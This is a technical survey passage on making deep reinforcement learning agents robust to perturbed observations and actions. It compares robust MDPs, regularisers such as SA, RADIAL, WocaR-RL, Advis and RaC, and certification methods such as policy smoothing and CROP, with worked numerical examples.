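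Guo and colleagues attacked an undefended version of the three-predator team and versions trained with PA-AD, with ATLA, and with M3DDPG, which trains each agent on the assumption that the others may act against it. With all three predators under attack, the undefended team lost 5.4% of its reward, while the defended teams lost 6.9%, 7.0% and 6.6% respectively. They conclude that a better-trained agent may be more vulnerable, because its networks give the attacker more accurate gradients to follow.

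The data do not fully support that conclusion. Rewards varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of about 70 around averages between 120 and 140. Each average covers 2,500 episodes, so its standard error is about 1.4 points if the episodes are independent. A loss of nine or ten points is then very unlikely to be chance, but the losses of defended and undefended teams differ by only one to two and a half points, which could be. The pattern disappeared in the six-predator team. With three agents under attack, the undefended team and the PA-AD team both lost 4.8%, and the ATLA team lost 3.2%.

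The results do support the narrower claim that training against false observations gave no measurable protection against the joint attack in the three-predator team. Most of the damage came through the actions. The PA-AD team's loss was 5.2% when the attack altered only its actions and 3.3% when it altered only its observations. All the losses are small, and the attack is a simple gradient method that plans one step at a time. An attacker that learned to combine false observations with altered actions over a whole episode, as SA-RL does with observations alone, would be a harder test.

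## How does robust learning build the worst case into the objective?

At each update, a robust learning algorithm estimates how much harm a permitted disturbance could do and adjusts the policy to limit that harm. This calculation replaces the attacker that the agent practises against in adversarial training. The approach is older than deep reinforcement learning and was first used to handle modelling errors, not attacks.

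### Robust Markov decision processes

An engineer who models a task as an MDP usually has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warn that the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in these estimates. They and Iyengar (2005) replace each estimate with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, which contains every distribution over next states that the engineer considers plausible. The agent then maximises its return under the worst of these distributions.

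Suppose the car can take a short icy road or a long dry one. On the icy road, it earns a reward of 100 for arriving and $-100$ for hitting the wall, while the dry road always earns 70. If the estimated chance of a collision is 0.05, the icy road is worth $0.95 \times 100 - 0.05 \times 100 = 90$ and the car should take it. But if the data show only that the chance lies between 0.01 and 0.2, the icy road's worst-case value is 60, and a robust policy takes the dry road.

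The robust Bellman equation applies this reasoning at every step:

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

The equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is valid only if the uncertainty set is "rectangular", meaning that choosing the worst distribution for one state and action does not restrict the choice for any other. One can then solve the problem state by state, as in an ordinary MDP, and some deterministic policy is optimal. In an earlier paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), Nilim and El Ghaoui defined the sets by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With these sets, the robust calculation has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one.

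The independence assumption is often false. Suppose a car drives out and back along a road with a steady wind blowing along it in an unknown direction. The car must have a tailwind on one leg, but a rectangular set allows a headwind on both. The policy is then too cautious, because it is optimised against a worst case that can't happen. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses observed history to make the set large enough to contain the true parameters with a chosen probability, so the resulting guarantee holds only with that probability.

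### Disturbed actions

Action-robust learning applies the same idea to the agent's commands. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), define two versions. In the probabilistic version, an adversary takes control at each step with some probability $\rho$ and performs the worst possible action. The best achievable value is

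$$V(s) = \max_a \,(1-\rho)\,Q(s,a) + \rho \min_b Q(s,b)$$

where $Q$ already includes the chance of later interventions. The second term does not depend on the agent's choice $a$, so the agent still picks the action with the highest $Q$. Its caution comes from $Q$ itself: a lane beside the wall has a low value because a single hostile turn there would end the trip.

This version is close to a robust MDP. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) relates it to uncertainty sets based on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. An adversary that intervenes with probability $\rho$ can shift the next-state distribution by at most $\rho$ in this distance.

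The noisy version blends the agent's action with the adversary's at every step, giving the adversary's action a weight of $\alpha$. It suits continuous actions such as steering angles, where a blend of two valid actions is also valid. It generally requires a randomised policy for optimal play, whereas the probabilistic version always has a deterministic optimal policy.

### Why false observations are a different problem

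In all these models the agent observes the true state, so it can work out its best response to each state separately. It can't do this in a state-adversarial MDP, because several true states can produce the same observation, and a response that is better for one of them can be worse for another.

The three-state world of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, puts numbers on this conflict. Action 2 earns a reward of 1 in state 1, and action 1 earns a reward of 1 in states 2 and 3. The attacker can report any state as any other, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Without an attacker, the best policy has a return of 100 from every state. Under the strongest attack, the returns are:

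| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either action with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A deterministic policy that uses both actions earns nothing, because the attacker can always report a state that leads to the wrong action. Always taking action 1 earns nothing from state 1, and always taking action 2 earns less than 50 from every state. So every deterministic policy earns less than choosing actions at random does from at least one of the three states.

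The example also shows why there may be no policy that is best from every state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must take action 1 whatever it observes, since the attacker would exploit any exception. But an agent that always takes action 1 never leaves state 1 if it starts there. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work might use another definition of optimality or policies that remember past observations. Most training methods avoid the problem by averaging the return over possible starting states, so that any two policies can be compared.

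### A limit on the lost return

Although a best policy may not exist, one can limit how much an attack costs a given policy. Let $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ be the policy's behaviour under the strongest permitted attacker, so that $\pi^{\text{wc}}(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ when the true state is $s$ and the observation is false. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \frac{2 \max |R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\Bigl[D_{\text{TV}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi^{\text{wc}}(\cdot \mid s)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

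Here $J$ is the expected return, $D_{\text{TV}}$ is total variation distance, and the average is over the states that the agent visits when nobody attacks it. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps over which rewards count, so about 100 steps if $\gamma = 0.99$. It appears twice because the attacker has about that many chances to change an action, and each changed action can affect about that many later rewards.

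Zhang and colleagues proved a similar limit in 2020 with the constant $2\bigl[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\bigr]\max|R|$. In September 2026, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* pointed out that the proof omitted a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the first term. The correction is proportionally small when $\gamma$ is close to 1. For rewards of at most 1, the constant rises from 182 to 200 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and from 19,802 to 20,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The 2026 version also replaces a maximum over all states with the average above, which matches what training programs calculate.

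Even the corrected limit is too loose to be a practical guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no attack can reduce the agent's discounted return by more than 100. The limit falls below 100 only when the average distance is under 0.005, which means the attacker can hardly change the agent's behaviour. The limit's main use is to justify penalising the distance during training. Useful limits on the return of a whole episode require other methods.

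### The SA regulariser

Most robust-learning methods for neural networks add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \kappa\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}$$

The weight $\kappa$ sets how much clean performance the developer will give up for robustness. Zhang and colleagues derived their state-adversarial (SA) regulariser from the limit above. For each state in a batch of training data, it estimates how far a permitted false observation could move the policy's action distribution, and it penalises that movement:

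$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SA}} = \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\bigr)$$

The distance $D$ depends on the learning algorithm. A PPO agent for a robot usually outputs a mean action and adds random variation of fixed size, so the penalty is the squared difference between the two mean actions, scaled by that variation. For a DQN agent, the penalty reaches its minimum once the action the agent prefers at the true state has a higher estimated value than every other action, by at least a small margin, at all permitted observations.

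Finding the maximum over $\hat{s}$ is hard, and Zhang and colleagues tried two approaches. The first, gradient search, looks for a bad observation but may miss the worst one, so it can underestimate the penalty. Ordinary gradient ascent can't start for PPO because the gradient is zero at the true state, so they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to each step. The second, convex relaxation, calculates an upper bound on the penalty over all permitted observations. In Pong, agents trained with either approach kept a perfect score under attack, but Zhang and colleagues could prove every action safe for the agent trained with convex relaxation and none for the agent trained with gradient search.

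Results from the SGLD version warrant some caution. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the original code implemented SGLD incorrectly and that later methods built on that code inherited the error.

The regulariser treats each state separately, so it penalises a change of steering on an open road as much as the same change beside a wall, even though only the second might end the trip. It also does not distinguish good behaviour from bad. A policy that ignores its observations has a penalty of zero, like the random policy in the three-state world, and only the ordinary loss keeps the agent from learning such a policy.

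### Interval bounds and why they are loose

Suppose the car has two actions and its network is just two linear functions of a two-part observation:

$$Q_{\text{left}} = s_1 - 0.5\,s_2, \qquad Q_{\text{right}} = 0.4\,s_1 + 0.6\,s_2$$

At the observation $(0.5, -0.2)$ the values are 0.60 and 0.08, so the car goes left. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can move $Q_{\text{left}}$ by at most $(1 + 0.5)\varepsilon$ and $Q_{\text{right}}$ by at most $(0.4 + 0.6)\varepsilon$, which gives the intervals

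$$Q_{\text{left}} \in [0.60 - 1.5\varepsilon,\; 0.60 + 1.5\varepsilon], \qquad Q_{\text{right}} \in [0.08 - \varepsilon,\; 0.08 + \varepsilon]$$

Left is certainly the better choice as long as the bottom of its interval is above the top of the other interval. That requires $0.60 - 1.5\varepsilon > 0.08 + \varepsilon$, or $\varepsilon < 0.208$.

The choice is in fact safe well beyond that. To push $Q_{\text{left}}$ down the attacker must lower $s_1$, but to push $Q_{\text{right}}$ up it must raise $s_1$, and it can't do both at once. Bounding the difference takes account of this:

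$$Q_{\text{left}} - Q_{\text{right}} = 0.6\,s_1 - 1.1\,s_2 \;\ge\; 0.52 - 1.7\varepsilon$$

The difference stays positive up to $\varepsilon = 0.306$. For $\varepsilon$ between 0.208 and 0.306, separate intervals give a false alarm, because no permitted attack can change the decision.

The same loss of information happens at every layer of a deep network. Interval bound propagation passes on only the lowest and highest value of each unit, so the next layer treats units that depend on the same input as if they could vary independently. The intervals usually widen from layer to layer. CROWN, a convex-relaxation method, bounds each unit's nonlinear response between straight lines, which preserves part of the relationship between input and output. Its bounds are typically tighter but take longer to compute.

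### RADIAL

RADIAL builds output bounds into the loss. Oikarinen and colleagues introduced it in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020). In its version for DQN, the program calculates a lower bound $\underline{Q}$ for the chosen action $a$ and an upper bound $\overline{Q}$ for each alternative $y$, then penalises any overlap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RADIAL}} = \sum_{y \ne a} g_y \cdot \max\bigl(0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2} g_y\bigr), \qquad g_y = Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)$$

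The gap $g_y$ is how much higher the chosen action scores than action $y$ on the clean observation. It serves as a weight because confusing two almost equally good actions does little harm. The term $\tfrac{1}{2}g_y$ adds a safety margin.

In the example above, the gap is 0.52. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the upper bound for right is 0.33 and the lower bound for left is 0.225, so they overlap by 0.105. Adding the margin raises this to 0.365, and applying the weight gives a penalty of about 0.19, even though no attacker with that budget can change the decision. The penalty starts at $\varepsilon = 0.104$, about a third of the true safe limit.

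Unnecessary penalties can reduce performance. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), which proposes the rival method CAR-DQN, reports that RADIAL's clean returns fell markedly with a larger training budget, and attributes this to an overly strong constraint caused partly by loose bounds. It also points out that RADIAL protects whichever action the agent currently ranks highest. That action may be wrong early in training, and the penalty then makes the mistake harder to unlearn. The SA regulariser for DQN also takes the current action as its target, so the same objection seems to apply to it.

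For PPO, RADIAL bounds the probabilities of actions. It constructs a worst-case policy that gives each better-than-average action its lowest possible probability and each worse-than-average action its highest, then minimises PPO's loss under that policy. An action is better than average if its advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is positive. Because the advantage includes all the rewards that follow the action, RADIAL counts the later consequences of one bad action, but it assumes that the agent acts on true observations from the next step onwards and so does not account for a continuing attack.

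### WocaR-RL

Liang and colleagues designed WocaR-RL, short for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning, to account for continuing attacks. Their paper, *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), calls this adversarial training, although no attacker takes part. Instead, a second critic learns the value of each action on the assumption that the attack never stops. Its training target is

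$$y = r + \gamma \min_{\hat{a} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q_{\text{wc}}(s', \hat{a})$$

where $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that some permitted false observation could make the policy take in the next state. This has the same structure as the equation for worst-case value in a state-adversarial MDP, but the minimum is over actions, of which there are far fewer than there are possible observations.

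Suppose a GPS error could make the car turn into a wall at a certain bend. The worst-case value of entering the bend is then low. At the next update, the value also falls for any position from which the attacker can steer the car towards the bend, and over many updates the lower values spread to positions further back along the road. The policy can then learn to take another route, a response that the SA regulariser cannot encourage.

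WocaR-RL uses the second critic to reward actions with a high worst-case value and to weight an added SA penalty. The penalty weights each state by the difference between its ordinary value and the lowest worst-case value of any action there, so it penalises changes of steering more heavily beside a wall than on an open road. Although the published design includes these weights, Andam and colleagues found that the released code left them out.

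The critic's estimates can err in either direction. Convex relaxation may include actions that no false observation could cause, which makes the estimate too low. For continuous actions, 50 steps of gradient descent are used to approximate the minimum, but they can stop short of the worst action and make the estimate too high.

### Advis

Andam and colleagues developed Advis, or adversarial importance sampling, to estimate worst-case return without a second critic. Importance sampling uses experience gathered under one policy to estimate the return of another. It gives each recorded episode more weight if the other policy would have been more likely to produce it, and less weight if it would have been less likely. In Advis, the other policy is RADIAL's worst-case policy:

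$$\rho(\tau) = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat{J}(\pi^{\text{wc}}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho(\tau_i)\, G(\tau_i)$$

where $\tau_i$ is a recorded episode and $G(\tau_i)$ its return. Suppose the car steers away from the wall with probability 0.8 on clean readings, but an attacker could reduce this to 0.6. An episode with three such turns gets a weight of $(0.6/0.8)^3 \approx 0.42$, so safe trips count for less and collisions for more. The product covers successive actions, which is how Advis takes account of an attack that lasts.

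The loss can then maximise the estimated worst-case return, minimise the squared difference between that return and the clean return, or penalise the worst-case return only when it is lower than the clean return. None of the three forms was best on every task.

Products of many ratios are unstable. After 100 steps, the weight is about 0.00003 if every ratio is 0.9 and about 14,000 if every ratio is 1.1, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. To reduce this instability, Andam and colleagues increase the attack budget gradually, normalise or cap the weights, and calculate them over short windows of an episode. The windows limit Advis's horizon, so the paper's term "long-term robustness" means robustness over the length of a window.

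The worst-case probabilities are also only approximate. RADIAL's formula sets each action's probability separately, so the probabilities may not add up to one, and there may be no single false observation that would produce them all. The formula also uses advantages calculated for an agent that isn't under attack. The estimate is useful for training, but an attacker trained against the finished agent could do more or less damage than estimated.

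### Robustness as a constraint

All these methods require someone to choose the weight of the penalty. *A Unified and Constrained View*, by the same three researchers who developed Advis, proposes to learn it. The method, RaC (robustness as a constraint), maximises the return subject to a condition such as

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $\eta$ is the tolerated loss. With $\eta = 0.2$, the agent may lose up to 20% of its return under attack. Because the true loss is unknown during training, the program uses an upper limit $C$ on it. After each batch it updates the penalty's weight $\lambda$ by

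$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \nu\,(C - \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|)\bigr)$$

where $\nu$ is a step size. The weight rises while the condition fails and falls once it holds. An ordinary regulariser is the special case in which $\lambda$ never changes.

RaC-SA takes $C$ from the limit on lost return given earlier. RaC-Radial uses a new limit with two terms. The first resembles RADIAL's loss and measures the return lost to changed actions in the states the clean agent visits. The second resembles the SA penalty and accounts for the different states an attacked agent ends up in. The new limit gives a sound reason for combining RADIAL and SA, which earlier researchers had found to work in practice.

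The paper offers a similar but weaker argument for combining WocaR-RL with the SA penalty. Its upper bound on the lost return also has two terms, and by a standard identity that the paper uses, the first equals the negative of the lost return. Moving that term to the other side and halving both sides gives the original SA bound. The theorem is correct, but it supports only the SA penalty, because lowering the WocaR term on its own means increasing the lost return. A better justification is another theorem in the paper, which bounds the improvement in worst-case return from one update to the next. The third variant, RaC-Mono, uses that theorem to require that worst-case return never falls. The practical case for the combination is still strong, because adding the SA penalty on HalfCheetah raised WocaR-RL's return under the strongest attack from −89 to 4,397.

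Training with a tolerance of $\eta$ does not guarantee that the finished agent will stay within it. To keep training stable, the program omits some terms of the limit, estimates the largest reward from recent data and rescales the gradients. The constraint also applies to discounted return, whereas tests usually report the undiscounted total. With $\eta = 0.2$, RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah had a return of 5,903 without an attack and 3,728 under the strongest one, a loss of 37%. A stricter tolerance doesn't reliably help. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, the same method scored 888 with $\eta = 0.1$, 4,680 with 0.2 and 3,769 with 0.5. RaC therefore still has a setting that needs tuning, but it is easier to interpret than the one it replaces.

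The table compares the methods as implemented for PPO. The training times come from runs of two million steps.

| Method | What it estimates | What it penalises | Does it count effects over many steps? | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA regulariser | The largest change in the action distribution | That change | No | 2.19 |
| RADIAL | Worst-case action probabilities | High loss under those probabilities | Only the effects of one changed action | 2.40 |
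| WocaR-RL | The value of each action under continuing attack | Actions with a low worst-case value | Yes | 2.49 |
| Advis | Return under worst-case action probabilities | Low worst-case return, or its distance from clean return | Yes, within a window | 1.67 |
| RaC-SA | An upper limit on the lost return | Exceeding the tolerated loss | Only through the limit's constant | 2.50 |

Ordinary PPO took 1.18 hours, ATLA 2.53 and PA-ATLA 4.57. Robust learning often saves only a little time compared with ATLA. Its clearer advantage is that it needs no extra runs in the environment to train an adversary, which matters most when those runs are slow or expensive.

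### Changes outside the training budget

All five methods are designed for changes within the attack budget. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) examined other image changes and concluded that robustly trained Atari agents can be more fragile to them than ordinary agents.

Korkmaz compared agents trained with ordinary double DQN, with the SA regulariser and with RADIAL. The changes to the image were simple ones that need no knowledge of the agent: brightness and contrast, compression artefacts, a slight change of perspective, blurring, rotation and shifting. In BankHeist, for example, the rotation was 1.4 degrees and the shift was one pixel in each direction. Korkmaz measured the impact of each change as the share of the possible score that the agent lost:

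$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{score after the change}}{\text{clean score} - \text{lowest possible score}}$$

An impact of 0 means no harm and 1 means total failure. The averages over ten runs were:

| Change | BankHeist: ordinary | SA | RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | SA | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
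| Compression artefacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blurring | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shifting | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These figures give little support to the conclusion. Almost every change ruined the performance of all three agents. The one large difference favours robust training, because blurring ruined the ordinary agent's performance in BankHeist but barely affected the agent trained with the SA regulariser. Korkmaz used the same settings that had already proved damaging to ordinary agents, so the robust agents could hardly have done worse.

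A second experiment, which varied the size of each change, gives stronger evidence. When Korkmaz raised the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 units, robustly trained agents failed almost completely while ordinary agents were hardly affected. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as Korkmaz's other settings suggest, even the smallest of these shifts is about three times the budget of 1/255 that Zhang and colleagues used for Atari. The result doesn't contradict any claim about attacks within the budget, but it does mean that training to protect an agent within the budget can create new weaknesses outside it. The brightness of a camera's images would also change without any attacker.

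Korkmaz's explanation is that gradient-based attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, whereas a change in brightness affects its broad features. Training against the first kind may leave an agent more exposed to the second. An analysis of the images confirmed this difference but didn't test whether it causes the agents to fail.

A 2024 follow-up by the same author, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the directions in which a small change to the image most disturbs an agent's choice of action. Agents trained with the SA regulariser still had such directions. These directions differed from those of ordinary agents and fluctuated much more over time, which is consistent with robust training moving some weaknesses instead of removing them. Andam and colleagues cite both studies, but in their own tests of Advis and RaC on simulated robots, the learned attackers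 all stay within $\varepsilon$, so those tests can't show whether the newer methods share the problem.

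## What do formal guarantees cover, and what do they leave out?

An attack that fails to harm an agent is weak evidence of robustness, because a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a guarantee that holds against every attack within a stated budget. Some certificates cover a single action and others cover the return of a whole episode, but guarantees for single actions rarely combine into a guarantee for the return.

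### One action or a whole episode

A certificate for an action proves that no permitted false observation can change the agent's choice in a given state, as the interval bounds did for the car choosing between left and right. If every action in an episode has such a certificate, the attacker can't change the agent's behaviour and so can't lower its return.

A single uncertified action can undo this. Suppose the car loses 1 point per step, arrives after 50 steps and gains 100, for an undiscounted return of 50. All its actions have certificates except the tenth, where an attacker can make it turn the wrong way. That puts the car in a state it would not otherwise have visited, where the certificates for the later steps don't apply. Without further analysis, the guaranteed return is then only the lowest the task allows, even though 98% of the actions have certificates. If the task has a limit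 of 100 steps, that return is −200, because the car might lose a point at every step and then hit the wall.

One could also certify the states that follow the wrong turn, but some of those may remain uncertified too. If the agent has two possible actions at each of 20 uncertified steps, there are about a million trajectories to check.

Certifying every action can also be stricter than necessary. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a Pong agent's movements matter much more when the ball is approaching the paddle than when it is moving away. A certificate for the return can still hold when unimportant actions change.

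### Smoothing a policy with noise

Kumar and colleagues bound the return directly with randomised smoothing, a technique from image classification. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation and acts on the result:

$$\bar\pi(\cdot \mid o_t) = \pi(\cdot \mid o_t + \delta_t), \qquad \delta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If the noise moves the car's GPS reading by several metres at random, an attacker who adds one metre mostly produces readings that the car could have received anyway. The noisy readings with and without the attack follow two bell curves that largely overlap, so an outcome that is likely under one must be fairly likely under the other.

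The attack budget here covers the whole episode. If $\epsilon_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$ and $\|\epsilon_t\|$ its straight-line length, the attacker must satisfy

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\epsilon_t\|^2} \le B$$

It can spend all of $B$ on one frame or spread it over many. If the smoothed agent reaches a given return with probability $p$ when nobody attacks it, then under any permitted attack it does so with probability at least

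$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\bigr)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. An agent that normally wins 95% of its games has a guaranteed win rate of 87% if $B = 0.5\sigma$, 74% if $B = \sigma$ and 36% if $B = 2\sigma$. To bound the mean return, one applies the formula at every possible return and combines the results.

### Attackers that react

The proof of this formula is short for a classifier. The attacker picks a perturbation before the noise is drawn, so the attack shifts the bell curve without changing its shape. The Neyman–Pearson lemma then identifies the outcome whose probability the attack can reduce the most.

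The proof for a single observation extends to an episode treated as one long observation only if the attacker fixes every perturbation in advance. An attacker that watches the car can infer from its first turn which way the noise pushed the first reading. It can then push the second reading further in the same direction, or save its budget if the noise went the other way. The second perturbation then depends on the first draw of noise, so the readings as a whole no longer follow a shifted bell curve.

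Kumar and colleagues repaired the proof in three steps:

1. They showed that for any attacker that randomises, some deterministic attacker does at least as much harm.
2. They worked backwards from the end of the episode. Once the history up to a given step is fixed, so is the attacker's response to it. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the length of a perturbation affects the worst case, and its budget can move to the step before without changing the worst-case probability.
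3. Repeating this moves the whole budget to the first observation, when the attacker has seen no noise to react to. The attack again shifts a bell curve, and the classifier's formula holds.

The bound has to hold for every possible task, including ones where an early error ruins everything, so the first observation isn't necessarily the best one to attack in a real task. Kumar and colleagues constructed a one-step game in which an attack reaches the bound exactly, so no better formula exists without assumptions about the task.

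The bound can still be very loose in particular tasks. In Cartpole and a version of Pong that ends after one goal, the smoothed agent's certified mean return was higher than an undefended agent's return under an actual attack. The smoothed agents' own returns under attack were well above their certified levels. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether this gap came from a loose bound or a weak attack. They computed the attack using an average over 128 noise samples, while the agent acted on a single draw that the attacker couldn't predict.

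The certificate was useless for a full game of Pong, played to 21 goals. An error in one round of Pong barely affects the next, but the formula also has to cover tasks in which one error affects every later round. The budget needed to attack every round also grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the noise that the agent can tolerate stays the same. If an attacker uses $0.5\sigma$ on each of 25 rounds, its total budget is $2.5\sigma$, and an agent that succeeds 95% of the time without an attack is guaranteed a success rate of only 20%.

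### CROP

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, developed three kinds of certificate for agents that choose actions by their $Q$ values. In the first, which covers single actions, the agent averages its $Q$ values over many noisy copies of the observation. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. No perturbation shorter than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\bigr)$$

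can change the agent's choice. With averages of 0.7 and 0.5, $r$ is $0.26\sigma$. More noise increases $\sigma$ but tends to bring the two averages closer together, so too much of it shrinks the certified radius.

The second kind covers the return and resembles policy smoothing, except that the attacker has a budget $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, or at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ in total. The median return under attack is then at least as high as a lower percentile of the returns without an attack:

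$$p' = \Phi\bigl(-\varepsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma\bigr)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1\sigma$, this is the 16th percentile at 100 steps and the 2nd at 400. A similar bound on the mean is much looser because it subtracts a share of the whole range of possible returns. At 100 steps that share is 80%, or about 34 points on Pong's scale of −21 to +21, so even a perfect player would have a guaranteed mean of only about −12.5.

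The proofs of these two bounds treat the perturbations as a fixed sequence. But the percentile bound also holds against an attacker that reacts, because Kumar and colleagues' lemma gives the same formula for that case.

The third kind of guarantee accounts for the branches that open when an attack changes an action, as in the car's wrong turn. For each state, a program calculates how large a perturbation would have to be to make each alternative action possible. It then follows every sequence of actions that the attacker's budget allows until the episodes end. The lowest return on any branch is a lower bound on the smoothed agent's return, even against an attacker that reacts, because the tree contains every sequence of actions that the attacker could cause. The method needs a deterministic environment, and in the worst case the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state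 components.

Wu and colleagues applied CROP to agents from nine training methods. RADIAL had the highest certified robustness on the road-crossing game Freeway, and the SA regulariser with convex relaxation had the highest on Pong. Over a wide range of budgets, the tree-search bound equalled the return measured under a PGD attack. The true worst case must lie between the two, so where they agree it is known exactly. On Pong, however, the bound was above zero only with little noise and small budgets. Some agents with equal returns under attack had very different certificates. Either PGD missed weaknesses in some of them, or the bounds were looser for some agents than for others.

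### Lost performance and cost

Noise that hides an attack also hides information the agent needs. Suppose an agent wins 99% of its games with $\sigma = 1$ and 90% with $\sigma = 2$. Its guaranteed win rates are:

| Attack budget $B$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 | 91% | 78% |
| 2 | 63% | 61% |
| 3 | 25% | 41% |

Heavier noise helps only against strong attacks, but it lowers the agent's performance in every game. Training with noise reduces this loss, though the amount of noise an agent can tolerate varies greatly between tasks. In the CROP experiments, Freeway agents tolerated a $\sigma$ of up to 1.0, while a $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited most Pong agents.

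Certifying a return also takes many episodes. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 per agent, which at their reported speeds takes just over an hour for one-goal Pong and 11 to 13 hours for the full game. That is practical in a simulator but not on most physical robots. The number of episodes limits how strong the guarantee can be. At 95% confidence, even 10,000 wins out of 10,000 establish a win rate of only about 99.97%, so the guaranteed win rate drops to 50% when $B$ reaches $3.4\sigma$. During use, policy smoothing adds one draw of noise per observation, whereas CROP's averaged agent runs its network on many noisy copies of the observation at every step.

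### Certificates that account for risk

A good mean return can conceal rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify a different quantity:

$$U_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta G}\bigr], \qquad \beta < 0$$

where $G$ is the return. An agent that earns 10 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the other has a mean return of 9, but with $\beta = -0.6$ its $U_\beta$ is only 3.8. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $U_\beta$ approaches the mean.

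The threat model again has one budget for the whole episode and an agent that adds Gaussian noise. The method extends *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which finds a lower bound on mean return by optimisation. It considers every probability distribution over episodes within a certain distance of the unattacked one. Some of these are distributions that no attack could produce, so the minimum may be too low, but it is still a valid lower bound. The optimisation has only two unknowns. A program fits them to a small set of simulated episodes, then estimates the bound from a larger set with 99% confidence. For one type of budget, the distance is total variation, with the limit

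$$\varepsilon' = 2\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

Li and colleagues derive this limit by assuming that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, although their threat model allows perturbations at every step. The lemma of Kumar and colleagues implies the same limit for perturbations spread over the episode, so the bounds may well hold in general, but the 2026 paper does not include this argument.

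Li and colleagues tested budgets from 0 to 1 on a simulated Moon landing ($\sigma = 0.05$), CartPole ($\sigma = 0.2$) and a machine-repair task ($\sigma = 0.5$). Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than ordinary agents, especially for large budgets, even when the certified quantity was the mean. On the landing task, the bounds rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. This may be because caution helps only up to a point. In the repair task, a cautious agent repairs the machine when it is less worn, so a false reading is less likely to change its decision, but an overcautious agent wastes money on repairs.

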